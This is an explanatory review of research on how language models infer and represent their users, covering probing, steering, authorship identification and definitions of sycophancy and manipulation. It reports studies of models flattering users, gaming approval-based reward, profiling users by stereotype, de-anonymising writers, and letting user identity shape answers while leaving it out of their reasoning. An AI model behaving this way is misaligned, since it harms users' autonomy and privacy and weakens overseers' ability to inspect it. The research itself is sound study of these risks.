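# Instruction tuning, user modelling and the risk of manipulation by language models

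## What a user model is and how training could change it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit their answers to the user, often on slight evidence. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, the model gives the rate against the euro, even though the user hasn't named another currency. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show an unstated inference about the user. If the user asks for "the capital", the model answers Paris, and if the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead of the Eiffel Tower, the model answers for Japan. The guess can be wrong, since many people who mention the Eiffel Tower are American tourists.

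A user model is the information about the user in a language model's internal state that affects its responses. It is part of the language model's own activity, not a separate program or a stored profile. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, stress that the object of study is how the model represents the user, which may differ from who the user is. Researchers often call these states "beliefs", which can mean only that the states predict and steer the model's answers.

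The second half of the definition, about affecting responses, excludes a simpler explanation: the words "Eiffel Tower" might make the word "euro" more likely without the model representing anything about the user. In a colloquium talk, Viégas (2024) described the alternatives as "a world model or a word model". A probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations) labels the user wealthy given the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", but it might only be detecting an expensive car. To find out, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the answers change as predicted.

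### Why predicting text already rewards guessing the author

Training starts with pretraining. A neural network reads an enormous body of text and at every point assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it improves only by being less surprised. The product is a base model. Nobody tells it who wrote anything, but it gains by working that out, because people differ in what they are likely to write next:

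$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1},\dots,x_{t})=\sum_{a} p(a\mid x_{1},\dots,x_{t})\;p(x_{t+1}\mid a,\,x_{1},\dots,x_{t})$$

Here *a* is a kind of author, and $p(a\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$ is a guess at the author based on the text so far. A better guess improves the prediction.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrates this in a setting simple enough to check. An encyclopedia has three types of contributor. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no byline. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, a network that ignores authorship can do no better than even odds when predicting which set the next proposition will come from, a loss of one bit per proposition. After five A-propositions in a row, however, the author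 is A-type with probability 32/33, because an O-type author opens that way in only one of 32 articles. A network that infers this can reduce its expected loss on the next proposition to about 0.11 bits.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design than today's models) on 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long. A linear classifier recovered the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, though the network's training data contained no author labels. If each proposition is one token, that is about as well as any reader could do, since one O-type article in sixteen opens with five propositions from a single set by chance. The information also affected the network's output. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

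Real authors do not recite lists of propositions, and Andreas acknowledges that real models infer their states much less cleanly. But the effect also appears in networks trained on real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One neuron predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at an extreme value set the tone of the reviews the network wrote. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a stronger result for transformers, the different architecture that current language models use. Transformers trained to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states learned to encode the whole probability distribution over those states, not just a single best guess. These results show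 that the incentive exists and that networks can respond to it. But a person is a far more complicated source than a three-state process, so the results do not show how much a large model extracts from an ordinary message.

### What the later stages reward

A base model continues a text as its author might, rather than replying to a user. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are a common kind of text. Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three kinds of optimisation.

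Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes first. It trains the model on example requests with good responses, set in a template that marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 used roughly ten thousand examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that in many recipes it covers only the response. In those recipes, predicting what the user will type no longer lowers the loss, so information about the user helps only where the good answer depends on who is asking. If the example answers treat everyone alike, instruction tuning rewards disregarding the user. However, *Language Models Model Us* (2024) conjectures, without testing it, that fine-tuning probably teaches a model a special role for "the current user", about whom it draws inferences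 that it would not draw about authors in general.

Preference optimisation trains a model on whole responses. Human or AI judges compare two responses to the same request, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that predicts the judges' choices, then train the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns directly from the comparisons. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward only approximates what people want, and maximising it without restraint makes the responses worse. This stage therefore rewards approval. Choi and colleagues argue that it naturally leads models to form user models, since a response tailored to the judge scores higher, and that a more accurate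 user model helps a model both earn reward legitimately and game it. The argument seems right, but it requires the judge's tastes to leave some trace in the conversation. A paid labeller who rates answers to a stranger's question leaves much less of a trace than a user who rates their own chat.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. The result of the check does not depend on who asked, so this stage does not directly reward modelling the user. It does teach models to reason at length before answering, and that reasoning is a new place where they may or may not mention the user.

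Developers no longer run each of these stages once, in order. Lambert describes 2026 recipes that train many specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then distil them into one. Researchers therefore need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between stages, to attribute a change in user modelling to a particular stage. The developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

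Post-training may add little to a model's ability to infer things about its users. On what Lambert calls the elicitation view, a base model already has most of the ability, and post-training draws it out. *LIMA* proposed an earlier and stronger version, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment only selects a format. If so, a base model could already infer about authors whatever the chatbot built from it can infer about users. Lambert rejects the stronger version because reinforcement learning on mathematics alone can teach a base model long chains of reasoning that raise its scores on other reasoning tests. Lambert also expects the elicitation view to hold only for light post-training. Post-training took only about 5% of DeepSeek R1's total compute, but the share at leading laboratories has grown quickly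 since.

### Inferring, stating and using

The question of whether post-training strengthens user models combines three separate questions: whether it makes a language model infer more about the user, state its inferences more readily, or use them more.

If training makes a model infer more about its user, the model's internal state should contain more information about the user. To test this, a researcher could give the same conversations to a base model and the assistant built from it, and train the same kind of probe on each. If the probe recovers the user's level of education more accurately from the assistant, or after fewer messages, then training has probably increased the inference. However, training might only have rearranged existing information into a form that is easier to extract with a simple probe.

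Stating means putting inferences about the user into words, either in answer to a direct question or in the model's written reasoning. Comparing a base model with an assistant will almost certainly show a difference here, but the difference may mean very little. A base model may respond to "How old do you think I am?" with another question, while an assistant answers or has learned to decline. If correct answers jumped but a probe could read no more than before, that would suggest the model had become more likely to state its inferences, not better at making them. Direct questions can also miss information that is present in the model. Choi and colleagues trained a second network to read user attributes from a Llama model's activations. On real conversations, it identified users' gender 61% of the time, against 56% when they asked the model directly. The gap is modest, and they found similar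 gaps elsewhere in their tests.

To measure how much a model uses its inferences about a user, a researcher keeps the request fixed, varies the cues about who is asking, and measures how far the answers diverge. If they diverge more after training, but the probe recovers the inferences equally well from both checkpoints, the model has begun to use what it already inferred. Researchers can also change the internal state directly. When Holmov and colleagues shifted a model's inferred income for a user from middle to low, its travel suggestions became cheaper. Training can reduce this use too. If training penalised salary advice that depends on class, a model could estimate one user's income at ten times another's and still recommend the same salary to both.

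A network forms a representation of the user from the user's words. Later steps may turn that representation into a sentence about the user or use it in advice on another subject. Because these steps are separate, post-training can change what the model says about the user, or how its advice depends on the user, without changing the representation.

There is already evidence that models use information about a user without mentioning it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) told models that the user was a particular person, sometimes a well-known AI researcher, and gave them tasks to which the user's identity was irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30% of its reasoning traces. The later Opus 4.7 did so in fewer than 2%, yet its behaviour still shifted significantly with the user's identity. The study compared releases, not training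 stages, and most of the shifts were small. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points when the user was a prominent figure in AI. But anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model took less notice of its users. Holmov and colleagues conclude that training a model not to voice its judgements about users need not remove their influence, and may make them harder to inspect.

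### Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a user writes excitedly that they are about to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A sycophantic model calls it a wonderful idea because the user wants to hear that. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, so the same praise would not be sycophantic if the restaurant were a sound investment.

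A persuasive model tries to change the user's mind, for instance by setting out how often restaurants fail and arguing for a smaller stake, whereas a sycophantic model changes its answer to suit the user. Persuasion in this sense is open, so the user can see the attempt and resist it, but it need not be purely rational. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does, from which most smokers learn nothing new but which few people would clearly call manipulative.

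Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition even for humans. A fair example would be a model that detected a user's loneliness and hinted that a true friend would invest. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing accounts by four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), each of which has problems.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so raises its reward in training. Such incentives seem more like a cause of manipulation than part of its definition. A system may never act on an incentive it has, and it may manipulate without one, as when a language model imitates manipulative dialogue from novels in its pretraining data. Some definitions of manipulation nevertheless require an incentive, on the ground that a manipulator must stand to benefit.

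The intent requirement is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about some objective, and they make no claim about minds. Susser and colleagues, whose account they discuss, require manipulation to be intentional and to exploit a person's vulnerabilities in making decisions. Baron requires only that the manipulator aim at some result and be reckless about how they get it. For AI systems the problem is mostly practical, because nobody has an agreed way to measure intent in a network whose plans, if it has any, are hidden.

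Covertness has the most support. On Carroll and colleagues' account, people who know that someone is influencing them are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent and coerced if they do not, so manipulation needs some degree of concealment. For Carroll and colleagues, what must be concealed is how the system is trying to change the person. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also requires the objective to be hidden. An advertisement that plays on insecurity meets only the first standard, because everybody knows its objective but many viewers miss its method. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define these terms, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns against tying manipulation to it too closely. A victim of guilt-tripping, for example, often knows exactly what is going on and gives in anyway. For this sort of reason, one family of philosophical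 accounts treats manipulation as a form of pressure.

Harm seems the most natural criterion for manipulation and may be the most contested. Changing the default on organ-donor forms raises registrations by relying on people's inertia. This looks like manipulation with good results, though bypassing someone's deliberation is arguably itself a harm. Measuring harm also requires a baseline, because people change their views without any AI system. Deciding which changes count as damage is as much a political question as a technical one.

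Despite these disputes, manipulation can be defined as influence that works covertly or by exploiting a weakness, and that the person would not endorse if fully informed. Including weakness lets the definition cover guilt trips. The endorsement condition follows Choi and colleagues' rule of thumb that a personalised behaviour is likely legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. This test is imperfect because successful influence can change what a person endorses, so it matters whether the person is asked before or after being influenced. Deception, meaning an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, is one form of manipulation, but manipulation can also use true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by truthfully telling them about recent crashes.

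The same response can fall under more than one of these headings. Flattery that keeps a lonely user coming back is sycophantic, and it is also manipulative if it exploits the loneliness in a way the user would reject if they saw it. These behaviours require different amounts of user modelling. A model can flatter without knowing anything about the user, because praise pleases nearly everyone. To agree with an opinion the user has not yet stated, the model has to guess that opinion, and to exploit a particular weakness, it has to respond in some way to signs of that weakness. *Language Models Model Us* draws a comparison with con artists, who need a good sense of what a victim already believes to stay believable to that person over a long time.

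## What language models can infer about a person from text

The simplest way to test what a model can infer about someone is to show it their writing and ask. Researchers have done this for demographics, expertise and beliefs, with very uneven results. From a few hundred words, a model can usually infer the writer's gender, and often their ethnicity and level of education. Expertise is much harder to infer, and in one careful test the models probably did worse than they would have by giving the same answer for everyone. Small models predict individual opinions only modestly better than chance, even when given a good deal of information about the person.

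### Demographics

*Beyond Memorization*, published by Staab and co-authors in 2023, drew attention to the subject by testing several language models on Reddit posts. According to *Language Models Model Us*, larger models were consistently better at inferring the writers' characteristics. The models were scored against what human investigators could work out about each writer, so a high score meant agreement with a careful human reader, who could also be wrong.

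*Language Models Model Us* (2024) compared GPT-3.5's guesses about people with their actual demographic details. The texts were essays from 2012 profiles on the dating site OKCupid, about 300 words per person, and most runs covered 300 people. GPT-3.5 read each text, followed by a plain question such as "Is the author of the preceding text male or female?", and had to choose one of the listed answers. The baseline guesses were based only on how common each label was in the sample.

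| Attribute | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 Brier score | Baseline Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50.4% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60.2% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Education | 79% | 55.6% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 66% | 53.2% | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The Brier score measures the probabilities behind the answers. For each text it is

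$$B=\sum_{k}(p_k-y_k)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gave to label *k*, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. It runs from 0, for a certain and correct answer, to 2, for a certain and wrong one.

GPT-3.5 clearly extracted some information about gender, ethnicity and education from the essays. On sexual orientation, it was much less accurate than a baseline that labels everyone straight. A third of its answers were wrong but only 7% of the sample was not straight, so it must have mislabelled many straight people. On age, it was more accurate than the baseline, but its Brier score was worse because its probabilities were overconfident. After the probabilities were recalibrated against known answers, the Brier scores for both orientation (0.18) and age (0.31) were better than the baseline's. The essays probably contained some evidence about both attributes,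 and GPT-3.5 gave it too much weight.

The gender result was fairly robust. Removing every profile with words that revealed the author's gender lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy was 80% on student essays about set topics, which were written too recently for GPT-3.5 to have seen them in training. A brief trial of GPT-4 Turbo showed no clear improvement, which is hard to reconcile with Staab and co-authors' finding about scale.

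Real people's characteristics are also harder to infer than those of invented people. *Language Models Model Us* cites work from Viégas's group in which a language model played users with assigned characteristics. GPT-4 identified the age of those users 88% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5 managed 66% on real essays, even with only two age groups to choose from. The comparison is loose because the models and texts differ, but a model playing a retired person may well use the same clichés that another model uses to infer age.

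By 2025, models with web browsing could also look people up. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o3 the usernames of 1,384 X users who had reported their demographics in a 2018 survey. The models could browse the web and had to complete a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" with one of the listed options. They again inferred gender most reliably, and political orientation least reliably. Both models were more than 50% accurate on every attribute, except for o3 on political orientation.

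Random guessing would give 50% on gender, 33% on political orientation or social class, and 25% on age, but this baseline is easy to beat. One of the four age options covered everyone from 25 to 64, in a survey whose median participant was 33. The researchers also merged three of the five political categories into "moderate" and three of the five social classes into "middle". Someone who always chose the broad middle option might well have passed 50% too.

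It is also unclear how much the models relied on what people had written. In a smaller test, Alizadeh and colleagues set up 48 invented accounts. X suspended 21 of them, leaving only a name and a picture visible. The models' guesses about gender and politics were about as accurate for the suspended accounts as for the ones they could read. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the models inferred gender mostly from first names.

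### Expertise

Knowing a user's expertise is more useful to an assistant than knowing their gender, because expertise determines how much the assistant should explain. To study expertise, *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026) collected 515 conversations between paid participants and a shopping assistant. Each participant read a short story about a need, such as photographing birds in flight, and had to find the one product that fitted it. Beforehand, they judged 30 statements about that kind of product as true or false. The bottom fifth on this test counted as novices, the top fifth as experts, and everyone else as intermediate.

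GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B then read the transcripts, with a short definition of each level, and rated the participant from 1 to 3. Their accuracy ranged from 21% to 49%, depending on the model, the wording of the instructions and whether the instructions included worked examples. Two models that the researchers trained on 310 of the conversations reached about 52%. Random guessing among the three levels would be right a third of the time. No model matched the accuracy of always answering "intermediate", which should be about 60% because that group makes up about three-fifths of the participants.

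Accuracy understates a model's ability here, because a model can raise its accuracy by ignoring novices and experts altogether. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members that a model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages this over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With these class proportions, random guessing would score about 0.31. The best model scored 0.38, which is too small an improvement to base an explanation on.

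A person's messages contain faint cues to their expertise, but a talkative novice can easily be mistaken for a terse expert. Experts mentioned 9.0 technical features per conversation, compared with 6.8 for novices, and wrote slightly longer messages (17 words compared with 14). Both groups talked more about features than about what they wanted the product for.

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) reports much better results on an easier task. Forty university students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 estimated these ratings from the text of the questions with an average error of 0.49 levels. The error fell to 0.40 when the model also received data on typing speed, pauses and corrections. Random guessing had an error of 1.60, but always answering "novice" would have had an error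 of about 0.95, because about half the ratings were "novice".

GPT-4.1 still did clearly better than that, but its prompt included ten other questions from the same student, each with the student's own rating. The prompt also included an instruction to start from that student's usual level and normally move by at most one step. The error was larger when the examples came from other students.

Another problem is that GPT-4.1 learned to predict how expert students felt, which may not match how expert they were. In the shopping study, self-described experts found the right product less often than self-described novices (36% against 44%), whereas participants who scored as experts on the test did better than those who scored as novices (40% against 36%). Kostric and colleagues concluded that self-assessment is a misleading measure of expertise.

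The model's estimate of a student's expertise can still be useful. When 16 of the students returned to rate new answers to their earlier questions, they gave answers that ignored their expertise an average of 3.59 out of 5. Answers tailored to the model's estimate averaged 3.98, close to the 4.01 for answers tailored to the students' own ratings of their expertise.

### Beliefs

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models predict a person's opinions from demographics and from the person's other opinions. It uses data from 5,775 users of Debate.org, a site where people voted on propositions such as "Euthanasia should be legal." The researchers asked nine open models to predict the latest fifth of each user's votes. The models received no information about the user, a demographic profile, the user's earlier stances, or both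 the profile and the stances. The researchers removed earlier stances that closely resembled the one to predict. The table gives macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the nine models. Random guessing scores about 50.

| Topic | No information | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
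| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Technology | 47.1 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |

Overall, earlier stances were only half a point better than demographics as predictors. Demographics did slightly better on religion and politics, while earlier stances did clearly better on sports and technology, where adding demographics made the predictions worse. Malone and colleagues take this to mean that religious and political beliefs are closely linked to social identity, while opinions about sports depend more on personal experience.

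Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that the demographic profile included the user's declared political and religious ideology as well as age, income and education. A model told that a user is agnostic can predict their view on whether the universe needs a creator, but that is hardly a prediction from demographics in the ordinary sense. On the two topics where demographics predicted better than earlier stances, the profile already contained a summary of the user's beliefs. A fairer comparison would probably favour earlier stances more.

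These scores also overstate how well a chatbot could predict beliefs in an ordinary conversation, because the models were given the profile. A chatbot would usually have to infer the profile first, and its mistakes would carry over into its predictions. On the other hand, the nine models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest, Phi-4, did best (63.5 with both kinds of information). A frontier model might do considerably better. Nobody has measured how well a human would do on the same task, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

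### Recognising familiar writers

Language models can identify some people from their writing. *Language Models Model Us* mentions an early case in which GPT-4's base model named the prolific blogger Gwern from a 300-word comment with 92% confidence. Some reports rate base models above assistants at this task. By late 2026, models could also identify many ordinary professionals and hobbyists.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked them to name its author, without web access, other samples of the person's writing or a list of candidates. One set of texts was 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for the machine-learning conference ICML 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Picking at random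 from the full list of 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

Given recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 found the author's username for 31% of them, and for 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year. When it put its chance of being right at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

These results come from recalling people whose writing the model already knew. A model cannot work out who wrote a text unless it has learned elsewhere how that person writes or what they work on. Fable 5.2 named the writer of only 2% of comments by Reddit users who had not been active in the forum over the past year. Claude Opus 5.5 named none of the unknown writers behind the 91 stories.

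To test this explanation, Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Letting it reason for longer raised its accuracy from 8% to 38% on slightly familiar Reddit users, while its accuracy on very familiar users stayed near 90%. Longer reasoning can sometimes help models retrieve obscure facts in the same way.

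In another experiment, Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of particular Reddit users, given only the username and forum, and then tried to name the user from each imitation. It succeeded for 45% of the accounts that it both called familiar and could identify from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither called familiar nor could identify. The model evidently contained information about the accounts it named before it was given any text.

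A model that recognises a writer does rely partly on clues it could also use to infer things about a stranger. When Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer of one paper, it cited British spelling, slightly non-native syntax and a specialist's view of a debate about income and wellbeing. But the study scored only whether the model named the right person, so it cannot show how often inferences from such clues were correct for people the model had never come across. For a familiar writer, the distinction between recognition and inference may matter little in practice, because a correct name gives the model access to everything it has learned about that person, including things the text never hinted at.

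### What models infer without being asked

In all these studies, the researchers asked the model to infer something about the person. The concern is that a model also makes such inferences when a user only asks about mortgages or back pain, and adjusts its answer to match. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) calls this implicit personalisation. A model's success when asked doesn't show that it makes these inferences in normal use.

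*DAIQ*, an audit by Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), tested whether models guess who is asking a question when the text gives no sign. The researchers gave 18 models 212 such questions, including "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and told them to reason about clues and choose the asker's gender, race, income, location and education from two options each. The questions came from a benchmark rather than real users, so there were no right answers, and the researchers counted how often a model made a choice at all.

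GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 almost always guessed a person's demographic traits, such as gender and race, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models that guessed usually chose a white, educated, well-off man living in a city. Their explanations for choosing a woman tended to mention caring, empathy or planning, but they often gave no real reason for choosing a man.

Panda and colleagues regard any guess here as a failure, since the questions contain no evidence about the asker. That seems too strict for a model told to choose between two options, neither of which is "unknown". When the researchers let the models answer "Unknown" and told them not to rely on stereotypes, the models almost stopped guessing gender and race, but still made some guesses about education. The first result is therefore at least as much evidence of obedience as of a habit of profiling users. GPT-5's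 refusals also do not prove that it infers nothing, since an unstated guess can still affect its ordinary answers.

The audit included a small test of whether three models' ordinary answers reflected their guesses about the user's gender. For each question, the researchers compared a model's ordinary answer with the answers it wrote for a man and for a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. On questions where GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed a man, the average distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's. Effects across the three models ranged from negligible to moderate.

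Panda and colleagues read this as evidence that the model's guess about the user shapes its answer, but the topic of the question could explain both the guess and the answer. A question about looking after a sick relative may lead a model to guess that the user is a woman and also call for a warmer answer, even if the guess has no effect on the answer. Ruling that out would require changing the guess while keeping the question the same.

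Better evidence of unprompted inference comes from tests in which the model has to pick up a user's preferences from hints scattered through a long history. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a stereotype of that kind of person, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. The models evidently filled gaps with what is typical of a group, so they most often misread users who differed from it. They also struggled to tell users' preferences from other people's. They were right about users' own preferences 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to separate the two, as they would when helping someone shop for a vegetarian friend.

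## Finding the user model inside the network

A model's answers to direct questions do not reliably show what it has inferred about the user, so researchers also look for the inference in the network's activations. They then alter those activations to see whether the model's answers change. Both steps work well on conversations written to reveal something about the user, but the evidence that they work on real conversations is much weaker.

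### How probes and steering work

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Later layers build on these hidden states to predict what comes next. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot Meta released in 2023, each hidden state has 5,120 numbers.

Suppose researchers want to know whether the hidden states contain information about the user's income. They collect conversations with users whose income they know, run each one through the model, and save the hidden state at one layer and one token, usually the last. They then train a probe on the saved states, leaving the language model unchanged. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

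$$p(\text{well-off}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training finds the weights and constant that give the known labels the highest probability. For example, with a hidden state of only two numbers, 2 and 1, weights of 1 and −0.5, and *b* = 0, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. For an attribute with more than two values, the probe has a set of weights for each value. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on conversations it was not trained on.

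A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state, so if it predicts the user's income accurately, the network must already have put that information into a simple form. A more powerful classifier might derive the income from other information in the hidden state, so its success would reveal little about the language model. However, even a linear probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

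Steering tests whether the model uses the information. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a state along that direction raises the probe's estimate of the user's income. While the model writes its answer, the researchers add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state:

$$h'=h+\alpha w$$

In the example, setting α to −2 moves the state from (2, 1) to (0, 2) and lowers the probability from 82% to 27%. The user's words stay the same, so if the model now recommends cheaper hotels, the change to the hidden state must be the cause. But any large enough change to the hidden state can disturb the model's output, so a careful experiment also tests a change of the same size in a random direction.

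### TalkTuner

In 2024, Chen and co-authors, from Viégas's group at Harvard, used both techniques on Llama-2-Chat-13B to build a dashboard called TalkTuner. It displays the chatbot's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during a conversation, and lets the user change them. Real conversations are rarely labelled with these attributes, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with assigned attributes, producing between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute.

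The researchers trained two sets of probes. The reading probes used the hidden state after an added prompt about the user's attribute and were 94% to 98% accurate. The control probes, which they used for steering, took the hidden state at the end of the user's own message and were 91% to 96% accurate. The control probes are more relevant to ordinary use because they didn't rely on an added prompt about the user.

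Steering changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When the researchers set the model's estimate of the user's income to low, the model denied that direct flights to Hawaii existed. This single example is worrying, but it doesn't show how often such errors happen. A cheaper recommendation might suit a poorer user, whereas a false answer about flights only leaves them worse informed. Participants in a user study liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and made them feel more in control. This is evidence that people want such a dashboard, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

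### How much the wording gives away

The main objection to the accuracy figures is that the conversations made the task too easy. A language model told to play a teenager will mention homework, and a probe that detects talk of homework will appear to detect the model's belief about the user's age. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations. The classifier used only the frequencies of words, pairs of words and short strings of letters.

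| Attribute | Chance | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already allow, which here means the wording. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it covers:

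$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The true ceiling for these conversations is unknown, so Garg sets it at perfect accuracy (1), which can only lower a positive score. For gender, the rounded figures give (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, and Garg's unrounded figures give 0.27, so the reading probe covers about a quarter of a very small gap. For education, the score is −0.24. Tiny differences in accuracy change the score a lot when the gap is only a few points wide, so Garg relies mainly on comparing the raw accuracies. Every reading probe falls within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe falls below the floor.

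Other published probes do much better on this measure. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers was larger, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier trained and tested on the same data, but using only the wording, was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help to classify Spanish translations. The probes were right 97% of the time, which gives a normalised score of 0.94.

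The wording-only classifier for user attributes also became less accurate when Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, and was lowest for gender. The classifier had evidently learned, in part, GPT-3.5's way of playing a role.

The objection undermines the accuracy figures, but it doesn't show that the network has no user model. A network can infer things from a conversation only through its words, so a count of words that hint at a user's attributes could easily score the same as a representation of the user. Garg accepts this and concludes that conversations written to reveal an attribute can't show whether the network represents it.

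An earlier result partly answers the objection. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied probes trained on synthetic conversations to comments by Reddit users who had reported their gender. Without further training, the probes identified gender correctly 89.5% of the time. The wording-only classifier was only 76% accurate on gender when transferred between two chatbots, so the probes had probably learned something more general than the clichés of role-play. Settling the question would require testing the wording-only classifier on the same Reddit comments.

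### What steering still establishes

Garg's classifier can match a probe's accuracy, but it cannot change what the language model writes. In the Hawaii example, the conversation was the same before and after steering, so its wording cannot explain the new answer. Some direction in the network's hidden states affects the answers, and the researchers found it by looking for the user's socioeconomic status.

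It is harder to say what that direction represents. In the training conversations, poorer users presumably talked about discounts and tight budgets, so a direction learned from them might make the model write about cheap things without representing the user at all. This is the "world model or word model" problem from Viégas's talk, and steering alone doesn't solve it. Steering can also push a hidden state further than any real conversation would, so the result might never occur in normal use.

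To address both worries, Chen and colleagues compared steering the model's representation of the user with stating the attribute in the prompt. They found that the two had the same effects on the answers to 120 requests. As they raised the represented socioeconomic status step by step, the model suggested increasingly expensive items. A direction that only encouraged talk of cheap goods might also produce the rising prices, but it would be less likely to match the effect of describing the user on so many requests. The pattern appeared in every chatbot they tested, so it is not specific to one model.

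A model can also contain information about the user that has no visible effect on its answers. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers varied two things in 1,034 prompts to the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: whether the wording was typical of men or of women, and whether the name at the end was a man's or a woman's. Probes could detect the name's gender from the hidden states, though much less clearly than the style of wording. Changing the style altered the model's answers, but changing the name did not. The example is imperfect because the signal from the name may have been too weak to matter. Still, someone who had run only the probes might have expected the name's gender to influence the answers.

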